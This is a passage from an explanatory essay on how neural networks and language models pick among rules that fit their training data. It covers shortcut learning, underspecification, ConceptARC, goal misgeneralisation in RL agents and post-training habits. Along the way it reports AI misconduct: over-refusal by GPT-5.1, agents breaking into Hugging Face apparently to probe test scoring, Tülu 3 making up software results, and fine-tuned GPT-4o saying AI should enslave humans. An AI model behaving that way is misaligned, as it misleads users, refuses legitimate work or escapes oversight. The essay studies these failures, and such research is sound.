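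Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the order this theory predicts. The theory also implies that if a shortcut is right on every training example, adding more similar data will not stop the network from using it. If the complex feature is the unreliable one, more data can make the network less reliable by leading it to adopt that feature. Shah's networks are hard for the theory to explain. They had enough data to learn features that were always right and still didn't use them, so gradient descent does not always find the shortest message.

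These results also complicate the advice to choose the simplest rule that fits. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that one should distrust a simple solution to a problem that engineers have failed to solve for decades, because it probably relies on superficial features of the training set. This advice is sensible for recognising objects in photographs, but it depends on knowing beforehand that the problem is hard.

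### Predictive features and available ones

In the millimetre example, neither feature was simpler than the other, so simplicity alone doesn't explain which features networks use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Katherine Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily the network can extract it from the input and use it. Using datasets that varied the two independently, they found that networks can rely more on a highly available feature than on a more predictive one. Standard image networks trained on more natural pictures also relied on incidental features more than the statistics of the training data justified.

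According to their theory, a network with one layer of hidden units will inevitably have this bias, but a linear classifier will not. The linear classifier in the earlier example did follow *x*₂ because of its scale, but *x*₁ and *x*₂ never disagreed during training, so no set of weights was best. If two features sometimes disagree, a linear classifier trained until its error can't fall any further reaches one best set of weights. Changing a feature's units then only changes its weight to match, so scale affects how fast the classifier learns but not what it learns. In a network with hidden units, availability makes a lasting difference.

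The two properties are hard to separate outside such datasets. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses its own measure of availability and finds that availability increases the more closely a shortcut matches the true label. On a well-known set of pictures that places birds on land or water backgrounds, the measure could miss a shortcut when several were present and the network learned that one later than the others.

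### Equal scores, different rules

A network can score well on held-back examples without having learned the right rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this can happen. In one, the network relies on a shortcut that really does improve its score. The paper cites a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions that worried them. The marks may have reflected information that wasn't in the picture, so a network that ignored them would have scored lower.

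The other is underspecification, which the careless experimenter's cards illustrated. When training could produce many classifiers that score about equally well on held-back examples, the programmer can't use the score to identify the one with the intended rule, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the programmer gets.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights, among other things. The researchers then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily altered versions of these, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

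| Test pictures | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across the 50 copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and between two and eight times as much on the other tests. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on altered ones. Even when their scores were similar, the copies made different choices. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16 percent of ordinary photographs and 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures.

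A spread in accuracy on blurred pictures shows that the copies process pictures differently, but it doesn't reveal what rules they use. A test on the language model BERT comes closer to revealing them. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then had the models compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. Some models' answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual share of women in each profession, while for others it was only 0.3. All of them had scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. The task didn't require the models to use gender, and how much they did so depended partly on the seed.

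Underspecification also appeared in a larger image network and in ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease. The accuracy of the ten copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

### Texture and shape

The best-known dispute about which features networks use is whether they recognise objects in photographs by shape or by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures in which the two conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 percent of the time, and ResNet-50 chose it 22 percent of the time. Many researchers had assumed that image networks recognise a cat much as people seem to, by combining edges into parts and parts into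 a whole shape.

The network could use shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained it on versions of the photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, which made texture useless, the share of its choices based on shape rose to 81 percent. Hermann and two colleagues later traced part of the original preference for texture to the common practice of training on small random crops of each photograph, which often cut up the shape but leave the texture intact. By 2023, ViT-22B, a very large image model from Google, classified images by shape 87 percent of the time.

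In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Tom Burgert and colleagues challenge the original finding and object to forcing a choice between two conflicting cues. They suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. By this test, the ImageNet-trained networks depended mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture.

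Conflict tests and suppression tests measure different things. The linear classifier with weights *c* and 5*c* follows *x*₂ whenever the measurements conflict, so a conflict test would show that it strongly favours *x*₂. But if a suppression test sets *x*₂ to zero, an item in the category still scores *c*, which is positive, so the classifier is still correct without *x*₂. Geirhos's networks may therefore have followed texture when it contradicted shape and still have relied mostly on local shape in normal photographs. Burgert's results count against the broader claim that such networks recognise objects by texture, but they don't overturn the observation that people and these networks answer differently when shown a cat with an elephant's skin.

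### The same task for people and networks

Photographs allow only a loose comparison between people and networks, because people have seen objects all their lives and the networks have seen only ImageNet. With an artificial category, researchers can give both the same examples. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The category was type V in Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's list, so one feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six bugs, and the other two were exceptions. For each person, the researchers trained a small network on the same 240 trials in the same order.

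People and networks both began with the one-feature rule. When exceptions were mixed in from the start, people got only 44 percent of them right in the first of five blocks. This is worse than guessing, as would be expected if they were applying the rule to every bug. All 63 networks trained on this order also did worse than chance on the exceptions for a period. By the third block, 48 percent of people were following the one-feature rule alone and 25 percent were following it with its exceptions.

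The order of the examples made a large difference to how many reached the full rule.

| Order of examples | People with the full rule at test (%) | Networks with the full rule at test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions increase over time | 65 | 51 |
| Exceptions mixed in evenly | 44 | 41 |
| Exceptions decrease over time | 19 | 29 |

Some of this similarity is built in, because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and internal noise to match people's average accuracy, and assumed that the networks guessed at random on 30 percent of trials. The benefit of introducing exceptions gradually is better evidence of similarity, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. However, people taught in this order also did better on the ordinary bugs, while the networks did slightly worse on them. This disadvantage disappeared after an extra block with the usual mixture.

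The researchers propose that early training makes the network represent the bugs almost entirely by the feature in the rule. The other features then produce little activity in the network, so gradient descent changes their weights only slowly. If so, learners who have already practised a one-feature rule should have more to unlearn. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned to sort different bugs, either by one feature or by a rule that combined two. A gradual introduction of exceptions raised the share who reached the full rule from 42 to 79 percent among those who had practised the one-feature rule, and from 51 to 73 percent among the others. Networks showed the same pattern, which vanished when the researchers kept the hidden layer from changing. The evidence that people had stopped attending to the other features is indirect and comes from reaction times.

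As in Feldman's experiment, the labels left only one correct rule. The results show that people and networks reach it in similar ways, but they do not show that the two would choose the same rule if several fit the labels.

On other categories, they may find different rules simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the rules random networks most often produce have short logical formulas, as Feldman's theory would suggest, and low *sensitivity*. A rule's sensitivity is the average number of features per item that, if changed alone, would move the item into or out of the category. In 2022, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues reported a similar bias in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Sensitivity is easy to calculate for the six types.

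| Type | Difficulty for people | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| I | easiest | 1 |
| II | second easiest | 2 |
| III | middle | 1.5 |
| IV | middle | 1.5 |
| V | middle | 2 |
| VI | hardest | 3 |

A learner that favours low sensitivity should find type II harder than types III and IV, while people find it easier. Gradient descent also has no single useful feature to start from in type II, because "green" and "square" are each right only half the time on their own. In type IV, each of the three features is right for six of the eight cards. Rubruck and colleagues note that researchers widely believed ordinary networks were too flexible to match people on such tasks. ALCOVE, the psychologist John Kruschke's 1992 model, came closer by comparing items with stored examples and learning how much attention to give each feature.

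Type II loses its advantage for people when they can't attend to the features separately, so the mismatch may come from people's ability to ignore a feature completely. A plain network has to learn to do this by adjusting many weights.

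## The rules language models infer from a few examples

When several rules fit the examples in a prompt, the one a language model follows gives some indication of which rules its earlier training biased it toward.

### When two rules fit every example

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on prompts in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models had a strong bias towards labelling texts by sentiment rather than by a surface feature such as punctuation. This bias looks like Goodman's entrenchment, because GPT-3 had already learned from a great deal of text by people, who sort things by sentiment far more often than by punctuation. Networks that start from random weights, by contrast, often settle on whichever feature is easier to extract, and punctuation is surely easier to extract than sentiment.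 Adding an instruction or choosing more suggestive label words could shift the models towards the other feature, but strong biases were hard to override.

When neither rule is more meaningful than the other, simplicity seems to matter. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 strings of ones and zeros with labels that fitted two rules, copying the first digit and taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth digits. GPT-4 consistently copied the first digit. Since both rules predict every label, GPT-4's preference must predate the prompt.

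In other cases the examples favour the simpler explanation. Deora and colleagues also trained transformers on two kinds of symbol sequences. In the first kind, each symbol depended only on the one before it, and in the second, it depended on the previous three. A sequence of the first kind also fits a three-symbol rule, because such a rule can ignore two of the symbols. Yet when the transformers received a new sequence of the first kind, they predicted each symbol from only the one before it.

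The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule. With two symbols, A and B, a one-symbol rule has two unknown probabilities (how often A follows A and how often A follows B), while a three-symbol rule has eight. The three-symbol rule can produce more varied patterns, so it spreads its probability more thinly, much as a larger category does under the size principle. Consider a run of 160 symbols in which A and B follow every possible context equally often. If all values of the unknown probabilities are equally likely beforehand, this run is nearly 700 times as probable under the one-symbol rule as under the three-symbol rule.

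A model that prefers simple explanations may still fail to find them. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested whether models could find simple explanations for observations about a hierarchy of categories. In the deeper hierarchies, models gave better explanations when they were shown eight worked examples of the same depth. Eight simpler examples, each with a single hypothesis, made no significant difference.

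Models can also infer different rules from the same examples. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) reports a prompt that gives 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20, then asks for 15 − 8. Adding the numbers gives 23, while subtracting them and multiplying by ten gives 70. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered 23, and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 70. One question put to four older models doesn't show how often models differ, but it shows how easy it is to write an ambiguous prompt. The two rules agree only when the numbers are in the ratio 11 to 9, as they are in both examples. Almost any other pair would have been a diagnostic case, such as 5 − 2, where one rule gives 7 and the other gives 30.

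A few examples that fit only one rule can be enough for a model to infer that rule, even among many ambiguous examples. If a prompt teaches a model to translate English words into French, "menu: menu" fits both translating and copying, while "soldier: soldat" fits only translating (both pairs are from *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, 2026). *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, was still 95 percent accurate when seven of ten examples also fit copying. When the researchers removed the connections through which one example affects the processing of another, accuracy fell to 56 percent, and most of the mistakes were copies of the input. The model therefore processes the clear examples differently when ambiguous ones surround them, instead of treating each example independently, and this apparently lets the clear ones prevail.

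Getting the same answer from a model ten times is poor evidence that only one interpretation of the prompt fits. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with ambiguous descriptions rather than ambiguous examples. On average, the models' programs disagreed with one another 2.79 times as much as on the original tasks. But on 50 to 73 percent of the ambiguous tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically.

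### The number game

These prompts show what models prefer but not whether people would choose the same way. The number game allows a direct comparison. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used 255 sets of one to four numbers from an existing collection of human answers, in which at least nine people had judged, yes or no, whether other numbers belonged with each set. The researchers asked OpenAI's o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each.

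They then compared both sets of answers with those of a Bayesian model like Tenenbaum's, whose hypotheses are arithmetic rules and ranges of consecutive numbers. They measured the differences using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two patterns of answers are identical and 1 when they are as different as possible.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
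|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rules and ranges equally likely beforehand | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Best-fitting preference for arithmetic rules | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

On a scale where 1 means that ranges play no part, the best-fitting preference for arithmetic rules was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini relies more on rules and less on closeness than people do. But the two values differ little, and even the best-fitting version describes o1-mini badly, so the estimate is weak evidence about how o1-mini works.

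The difference between o1-mini and people is much clearer with only one example. Given a single number (15, 10 or 43), o1-mini accepted hardly any others. People accepted some numbers close to the example and some that fit the same rule, such as being a multiple of five. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

The last row of the table suggests an explanation. Some of the ranges contain a single number, and when 43 is the only example, the range from 43 to 43 has the highest likelihood. A learner who ignores how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand will therefore accept only 43.

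The yes-or-no form of the question is another possible explanation. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that 44 belongs with 43. If she answers yes only when the chance is above 50 percent, she will say no every time. Ten runs of a model that works this way would show no generalisation, even though the model assigned 44 a 30 percent chance. A group of people would still show some, because they differ in what they find plausible. Their average answers could look like those of one person weighing many hypotheses, even if each person followed only one. Tenenbaum avoided the cut-off by asking people how likely each number was to belong.

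Bazigaran and Sohn also tried GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, which generalised less systematically than o1-mini.

Newer models do go well beyond their examples. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 published experiments on people. One was the number game, for which the human answers came from the same collection that Bazigaran and Sohn used. After the numbers 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people accepted 41 as likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each accepted it in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd.

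Neither answer is a mistake. The models followed the rule that is shortest to state, "odd numbers". The range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers, half as many as the 50 odd numbers up to 100, so under the size principle three examples favour the range by eight to one. "Odd numbers that are not prime" and "one less than a multiple of four" also fit the examples, and both exclude 41.

Wu and colleagues chose this case because it shows disagreement between the models and people. They ranked items by how far the three models' answers were from people's, giving more weight to items on which people agreed. They describe the resulting cases as illustrative rather than representative, and they give no separate score for concept learning.

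Across all the experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59 percent of the variation in people's average answers on text, 58 percent on images and 43 percent on video. Wu and colleagues estimated that a perfect match would score 92 to 95 percent, based on the agreement between halves of the human samples. When they repeated 15 experiments with new participants, the new human answers accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the old ones, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so unreliable data probably doesn't explain the gap. But many of the experiments concern other matters, such as blame, physical events or what other people know, so these totals are a poor guide to how models choose rules.

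Wu and colleagues take the answers about 41 as a sign that people hedge between following a rule and judging by closeness, while models commit to the first compact rule that fits. But the two yeses and nine noes could also come from two people who had settled on odd numbers and nine who had settled on something narrower, without anyone hedging. Ten runs of one model are more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. Wu and colleagues also found that repeated runs varied less than people's answers did, with GPT-5.2 showing 72 percent as much variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 percent and Claude Opus only 10 percent. Each person's answers for many numbers would help show who was hedging.

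Language models answer more like people in a task with continual feedback. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used an earlier experiment in which people learned a made-up adjective such as "wudsy". People saw up to five shapes at a time, picked out the wudsy ones and then learned which they had got right. The rule might be "blue or small, but not both", or it might depend on the other shapes in the set. Language models given written descriptions matched people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian models, whose designers had supplied the logical operators. The match includes the early answers, when many rules still fitted, which is some evidence that people and language models start from similar preferences. However, Loo and colleagues also found that the language models and the Bayesian models inferred different kinds of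 rules, so a good match to people's answers does not show which rules people used.

### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with an intended concept, whereas the number game has no officially correct answer about 41. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are based on 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 30 test grids for each, or 480 in all.

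In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. In the text version of the task, a digit from 0 to 9 stands for each colour, and the choice of digit is meant to be arbitrary.

The researchers sorted the rules by hand. A *correct-intended* rule captures the designers' concept. A *correct-unintended* rule is a shortcut that fits all the examples without capturing that concept. An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples. Four people independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on about 85 percent of the rules on average.

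The next table covers the text version, in which the models could also write and run Python code. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

| | Correct grids (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule (%) | Incorrect rule (%) | Not classified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
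| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

Just over 27 percent of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 percent of Claude's and 7 percent of people's.

In one puzzle, the intended change was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits, put them in order and take the second smallest. That happened to be the middle colour's digit, so Claude got the right answer.

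Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the text version overestimates how well the models grasp the intended concepts. However, nearly half of the unintended rules that o3 and Gemini gave came with wrong answers, so the test grids were diagnostic in those cases, though accuracy did not reveal the rest. The paper's percentages imply that o3 gave an unintended rule on about 137 of the 480 test grids and got about 76 of those right, or 55 percent, compared with 96 percent when it gave an intended rule. For Gemini, the figures are 54 and 95 percent.

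### How fair is the comparison with people?

People in the ConceptARC study saw pictures, so they couldn't have used the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from digits, but nobody has tested this. The digits can't be the whole explanation, though, because when o3 saw the puzzles as images, 30 percent of its correct answers still came with unintended or incorrect rules. This comparison is also imperfect, because the prompt mentioned the digits as a way to describe the answer and o3 could use code to analyse the images.

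The human figure of 7 percent is also uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 percent of people's rules. Leaving those rules out raises the figure to 8.9 percent. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be about 26 percent, almost the same as for o3 and Gemini and higher than for Claude. That is very unlikely, since many were probably just badly written, but it makes the size of the gap between people and models less certain than its direction. The data also include no human rules for puzzles that people got wrong. Unintended rules made up 52 percent of o3's rules when its grid was wrong and 21 percent when it was right, so the missing human rules might also be unintended more often.

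Beger and colleagues did not classify the rules that newer models inferred, but they ran a preliminary test on GPT-5.2. They took two related sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&". Over two runs, accuracy fell from 77 and 81 percent to 63 and 67 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23 percent in both runs to 17 and 13 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The digits only represent colors, so a solver using just the intended concepts should do equally well with other symbols. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model has become overfitted to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, so the drop doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 was using the order of the digits.

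With images, accuracy had the opposite fault and made the models look worse than their rules.

| Images, with Python | Correct grids (%) | Intended rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

The models often found the intended rule and still produced the wrong grid. Many of these failures seem to come from poor vision, such as getting the grid's size wrong or putting a shape slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49 percent of o3's answers, 60 percent of Claude's and 77 percent of Gemini's. So a model that gives the correct rule but the wrong grid doesn't necessarily have what some researchers call Potemkin understanding, in which a model can explain a concept but can't use it.

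### Does the stated rule show the rule used?

All these percentages rest on the assumption that each model used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues tested this by checking whether each grid followed from the stated rule. In the text version, the grid followed from the rule in 98 percent of o3's answers, 94 percent of Gemini's and 92 percent of Claude's.

A match shows that the rule is consistent with the grid, but a different rule could have produced the same grid. In the middle-colour puzzle, both "take the middle colour" and "take the second-smallest digit" give the right answer. Claude described the digit rule, but it might have used either one, or neither.

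The evidence that o3 uses unintended rules is good, but it comes mainly from its wrong answers rather than from the 27 percent of correct answers that the study emphasises. About 61 of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule. Since only about 2 percent of all its grids failed to match their rules, at least 50 of those 61 must have been exactly the grid that the unintended rule required. This would be very unlikely unless o3 had used that rule or something very close to it.

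People's stated rules need the same caution, as Clement's and Hislop's experiments showed. Hislop's participants relied more on a rule when they had to state it first. The models' answers gave the rule before the grid, although the models also reason at length before answering. The human rules come only from puzzles that people had already solved, so someone could have solved a puzzle by noticing a superficial pattern and then described it with the obvious concept. The study would have counted that as an intended rule.

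A model may also use a different rule from one run to the next. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 test grids three times in the text version, without Python. The stated rule fell into the same class all three times on only 54 to 56 percent of the grids. o3's answers were consistently right or consistently wrong on 81 percent of the grids, so it must sometimes have reached the same result with different kinds of rule. Two runs of the same model had rules in the same class only 66 to 71 percent of the time. People who sorted the same rules agreed 85 percent of the time, so the sorting explains only some of the variation.

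A better check would be to give the model new grids on which its stated rule and the intended concept lead to different answers. They would have to come in the same conversation as the stated rule, because the model might use a different rule in a new one.

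## What reward training and fine-tuning teach beyond the examples

A system's training can fit several different goals, just as a set of labelled examples can fit several different categories. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in a game or some other environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designer chooses the reward, but the agent may learn to pursue any goal that would have earned about as much reward during training.

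### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward.

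The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

An agent that runs to the right hits some coins by accident, so its success rate can hide the problem. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. According to the paper, even this small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

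When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably in the test. But slightly loosening the link between place and reward was not always enough. In a maze game, they trained an agent to reach cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right. The agent kept using location as its guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

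The coin always lay next to a wall, so "go to the wall" was another unintended goal that fitted the training levels as well as "go right". To test whether the agent had learned that goal, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's two networks learned different substitutes for the coin from the same experience. The actor chose the agent's moves, and the critic estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to it.

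In a further experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so that position was no longer a clue. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about lines rather than yellow things, and the reward during training was the same in either case.

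### An agent that follows its partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a wrong goal that appeared in an agent built for another purpose, whereas the CoinRun researchers set out to produce one. (This is Rohin Shah, not the Shah of the experiments with digits and vehicles.) The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one round to the next. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner program that knew the order often accompanied the agent, although it could drop out partway through. Visiting the spheres in the right order and copying the partner's route therefore worked equally well.

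In the test, the researchers supplied a partner that took the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed it and did far worse than one that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to stop following. It had never earned a reward for following anyone, but one part of its training required it to predict where the partner was. This may have made the partner's position an especially easy feature to use.

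Another of their agents learned the wrong goal even though its rewards could have distinguished the two goals. It earned reward for apples, lost reward when a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training rounds lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always around. In rounds of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Shields had never earned it reward, but an agent that always favoured them would have done well in the short rounds.

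### Wrong goals, wrong rewards and lost skills

An agent can also fail because the designer rewarded the wrong thing, or because it no longer knows what to do.

| Failure | Example | Skill in the new setting | Reward in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | The designer wants the coin but pays for reaching the end of the level | kept | high |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The designer pays for the coin, but the agent runs past it | kept | low |
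| Lost skill | The agent that visits spheres gets stuck when its view is upside down | lost | low |

The last example comes from Shah and colleagues, who point out that a competent agent with a wrong goal can do more harm than a confused one. An agent that got stuck earned roughly zero reward, while one that followed the bad partner received a large negative reward.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a system learned the wrong goal or was trained with the wrong reward. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, and it had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they might have rated the advice highly. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

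Even when a system clearly has a wrong goal, its behaviour may not show which one. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns a customer's taste in flights from her past bookings. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. The customer, Alice, dislikes all three, so her weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant has learned weights of 1, −5 and 2.

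| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, direct, night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both prefer the direct flight, so the assistant has predicted Alice's choice correctly. Now suppose there are two direct flights, a day flight priced at 3 and a night flight priced at 9. Alice would take the day flight, but the assistant books the night flight. Someone who saw only this booking couldn't tell whether the assistant favours high prices, night flights or both. A choice between an expensive day flight and a cheap night flight would help to separate these possibilities.

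In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI company. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how their test was scored. But a single incident can't show which goal the agents had learned, because many different goals could lead to the same actions.

### Habits from parts of the training data

Language models learn unintended rules of this kind in *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers combine many sets of examples, each meant to teach a particular behavior, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues found in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) that models also learn accidental features of these sets.

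Researchers traced several such habits in Tülu 3, a model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released. About 11,000 training prompts taught the model to contradict users when appropriate. Around 250 of them asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the example answers denied the claim. These examples fit the rule "deny false claims about inventions", but also the rule "deny any claim in a question of this form". After training, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

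The 250 examples lacked diagnostic cases like the Franklin question. To check whether the examples caused the error, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer examples or adding questions about true inventions made wrong denials less common. Every version still rejected more than 90 percent of false claims, so rejecting false claims did not depend on wrongly denying true ones. Leaving out the whole set of 11,000 prompts lowered the rate of wrong denials further, which suggests that the other examples of contradicting users had contributed.

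Tülu 3 also learned habits from the vocabulary and formatting of its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single set of coding problems. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with code. One set of maths problems often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65 percent of its answers used mathematical software that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the software's commands 50 percent more often, made up the results and got more answers wrong. Later reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct maths answers, did not remove the habit.

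Murray and colleagues also searched for misplaced behaviour in commercial models. Their program wrote prompts, had another model score how inappropriate the answers were, and then wrote more prompts with the features that produced the worst answers. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. When the program searched for refusals of harmless requests, GPT-5.1 refused all 75 of the prompts finally selected for it, compared with 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

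The program selected the worst prompts it could find, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users meet such failures. But the failures did not depend on one particular wording. When the researchers rewrote the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate was still generally in the tens of percent. The training data for these models is not public, so the link to particular examples is much better established for Tülu 3.

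### From insecure code to hostile answers

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects that the examples never mention. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer was code with a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new programming tasks.

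The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Twenty percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. Among other fine-tuned models, the rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for some weaker ones. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. They chose the eight main questions themselves and had GPT-4o judge the answers, and they caution that the results may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

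The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Like models trained on secure code, models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the examples imply. A programmer who hides a flaw from someone who wanted working code is probably careless or malicious, but one who supplies a flawed example for a class is being helpful.

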